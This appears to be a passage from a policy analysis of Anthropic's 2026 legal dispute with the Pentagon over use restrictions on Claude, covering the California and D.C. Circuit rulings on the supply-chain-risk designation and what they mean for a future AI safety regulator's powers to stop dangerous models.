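The February order was part of a dispute that is the closest thing to a test of the US government putting pressure on an American AI developer. The dispute was over how the military could use Anthropic's technology, not over a dangerous model. Anthropic wanted stricter limits than the Pentagon would accept.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet control lethal weapons reliably and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

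On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, according to the California court, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

Anthropic refused. After Trump's order, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company. Amazon and Nvidia sell to the Pentagon, so the ban could have cut off the cloud services and chips they supply to Anthropic. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) called such a ban a death sentence for any company.

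The formal letters that followed in March were much narrower. They excluded Anthropic from certain government purchases under two laws, one for sensitive military systems and one for federal purchasing more widely. Challenges under the second law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the law firm Jones Walker, so Anthropic had to sue there as well as in California.

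#### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ordered a halt to the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 27 August she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the military purchasing law.

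The government's reasons were weak. It based them on a four-page memo that it wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. In the memo, it warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The law also required the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures, and the judge found no record that it had.

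Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which the judge said it was free to do, but it does not explain why an unrelated contractor should have to stop dealing with Anthropic.

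A safety regulator could avoid most of these mistakes. It could test the model, give the developer the results and a few days to reply, and explain in writing why a milder measure would not work. Its officials should be careful about what they post online. Because developers often criticise regulators, an official who calls a company arrogant on the day of a refusal gives its lawyers evidence of retaliation.

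The ruling is a bigger problem for any plan to make suppliers drop a developer. The judge found that the government's power to choose its own suppliers does not include a power to organise a boycott, so a regulator would need a law that clearly lets it give orders to Amazon or Nvidia.

The case also shows how quickly a court can interrupt enforcement. If a judge suspended a training ban for even three months, the developer might finish the refused model before the final ruling. The training ban would then be useless, though a ban on releasing the model might still be useful.

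#### The Washington ruling

The appeals court in Washington was more favourable to the government. In April, it refused to suspend the designation, saying it would not lightly override the Pentagon during an active military conflict. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

Much of the disagreement was over the meaning of "supply chain risk". Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors, not an American company open about its terms. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief on Anthropic's side. According to its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority decided that the law required no bad motive and that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered only deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

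The majority's reading helps a safety regulator, because the developer of a dangerous model usually means no harm and a law that required hostile intent would rarely apply to it. At the hearing in May, two judges had also suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in a supplier could justify excluding it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The court also let the Pentagon act immediately on grounds of urgency.

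But the purchasing law only lets the government stop buying a product, not halt training or keep a model from other customers. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, about 0.3% of its revenue at the rate of early 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company told the court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Even so, it completed a record share sale in November with the designation still in force.

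#### Where the litigation stands

The two rulings can both stand for now because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the wider purchasing law, but Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic remains void. The government's appeal against the earlier California injunction was still pending in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

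On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

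Neither case tested export controls, the power officials would be most likely to use after a refusal. Anthropic complied with the June export order, and no court seems to have ruled on it before it ended. An export order would be harder for a developer to challenge than the Pentagon's measures, because Congress exempted export controls from the law that lets judges strike down arbitrary agency decisions. The developer could still argue that an order violated the Constitution or went beyond the export statute, so the parts of the California ruling about free speech and fair process would matter most.

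### What misuse would cost

A government can use most of these powers against a company it dislikes as easily as against one with a dangerous model. The Anthropic case is an example, since the restrictions the Pentagon wanted removed were partly safety measures. Another administration could block exports of a developer's next model by claiming that the developer's refusal to serve the military made the model a security threat.

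Developers might respond by telling the government less. A regulator needs companies to report failed safety tests and strange model behaviour during training, often before anyone outside the company has noticed. A company that sees officials punish a rival over a contract dispute may keep its reports vague, which would make it harder for the regulator to refuse when refusal is justified.

Developers may also put more of their business outside the United States. Leicht argues that the Pentagon's threat gave developers a reason to keep some of their computing in allied countries, and gave those countries a reason to build a backup in case the United States overreached. Chatham House warned that the dispute would damage trust in American technology when many governments were already looking for alternatives. There is little evidence of such a shift so far. Anthropic stayed in San Francisco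 and listed in New York. But a shift would show first in where companies build their next data centers, which take years to complete.

If developers do hedge, each use of these powers makes the next one less effective. The United States might accept that loss to stop a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but accepting it to win a dispute over contract terms would make much less sense.

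### A narrow law or the existing powers?

One reason for a new law is that courts defer most to a president when Congress has clearly authorised the action, as the tariff ruling suggests. A law written for refused models would give courts specific rules to apply, so the government would not have to describe a safety problem as a foreign threat or a purchasing risk.

Congress could also make the regulator less dependent on other offices. For example, a refusal could automatically trigger an export licence requirement for the model's weights and oblige cloud companies to stop the training. The regulator could also have the right to go to court itself. To prevent abuse, the law could limit refusals to dangerous capabilities that the regulator had tested for, and make each order expire after a few months unless a judge renewed it. The Pentagon could not have used such a law against Anthropic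 in February, because it had no complaint about what Claude could do.

There are good arguments for relying on existing powers instead of passing a narrow law. The existing powers are available now, whereas Congress has passed none of the AI bills. Officials used them to restrict two models within a day in June. A narrow law might also define dangerous models badly and fail to cover the next kind.

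Passing an AI law could weaken the president's other powers. In the steel case, several justices ruled against Truman partly because Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize businesses in labour disputes and decided not to. If Congress gave a regulator power over the release of AI models but not their training, a developer could argue that Congress had meant to leave training unregulated.

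A narrow law would not prevent abuse by itself, either. The president could ignore it and use IEEPA or the purchasing laws, unless Congress made the new procedure the only way to restrict a model on safety grounds. Congress set a similar rule for national security wiretaps in 1978, but President George W. Bush authorised surveillance outside that procedure after the attacks of September 2001.

Still, export controls and sanctions depend on something or someone foreign being involved, and no president can easily fill that gap. If the developer stayed in Texas and kept training there with its own money and the chips it already had, officials would struggle to find a law it was breaking.
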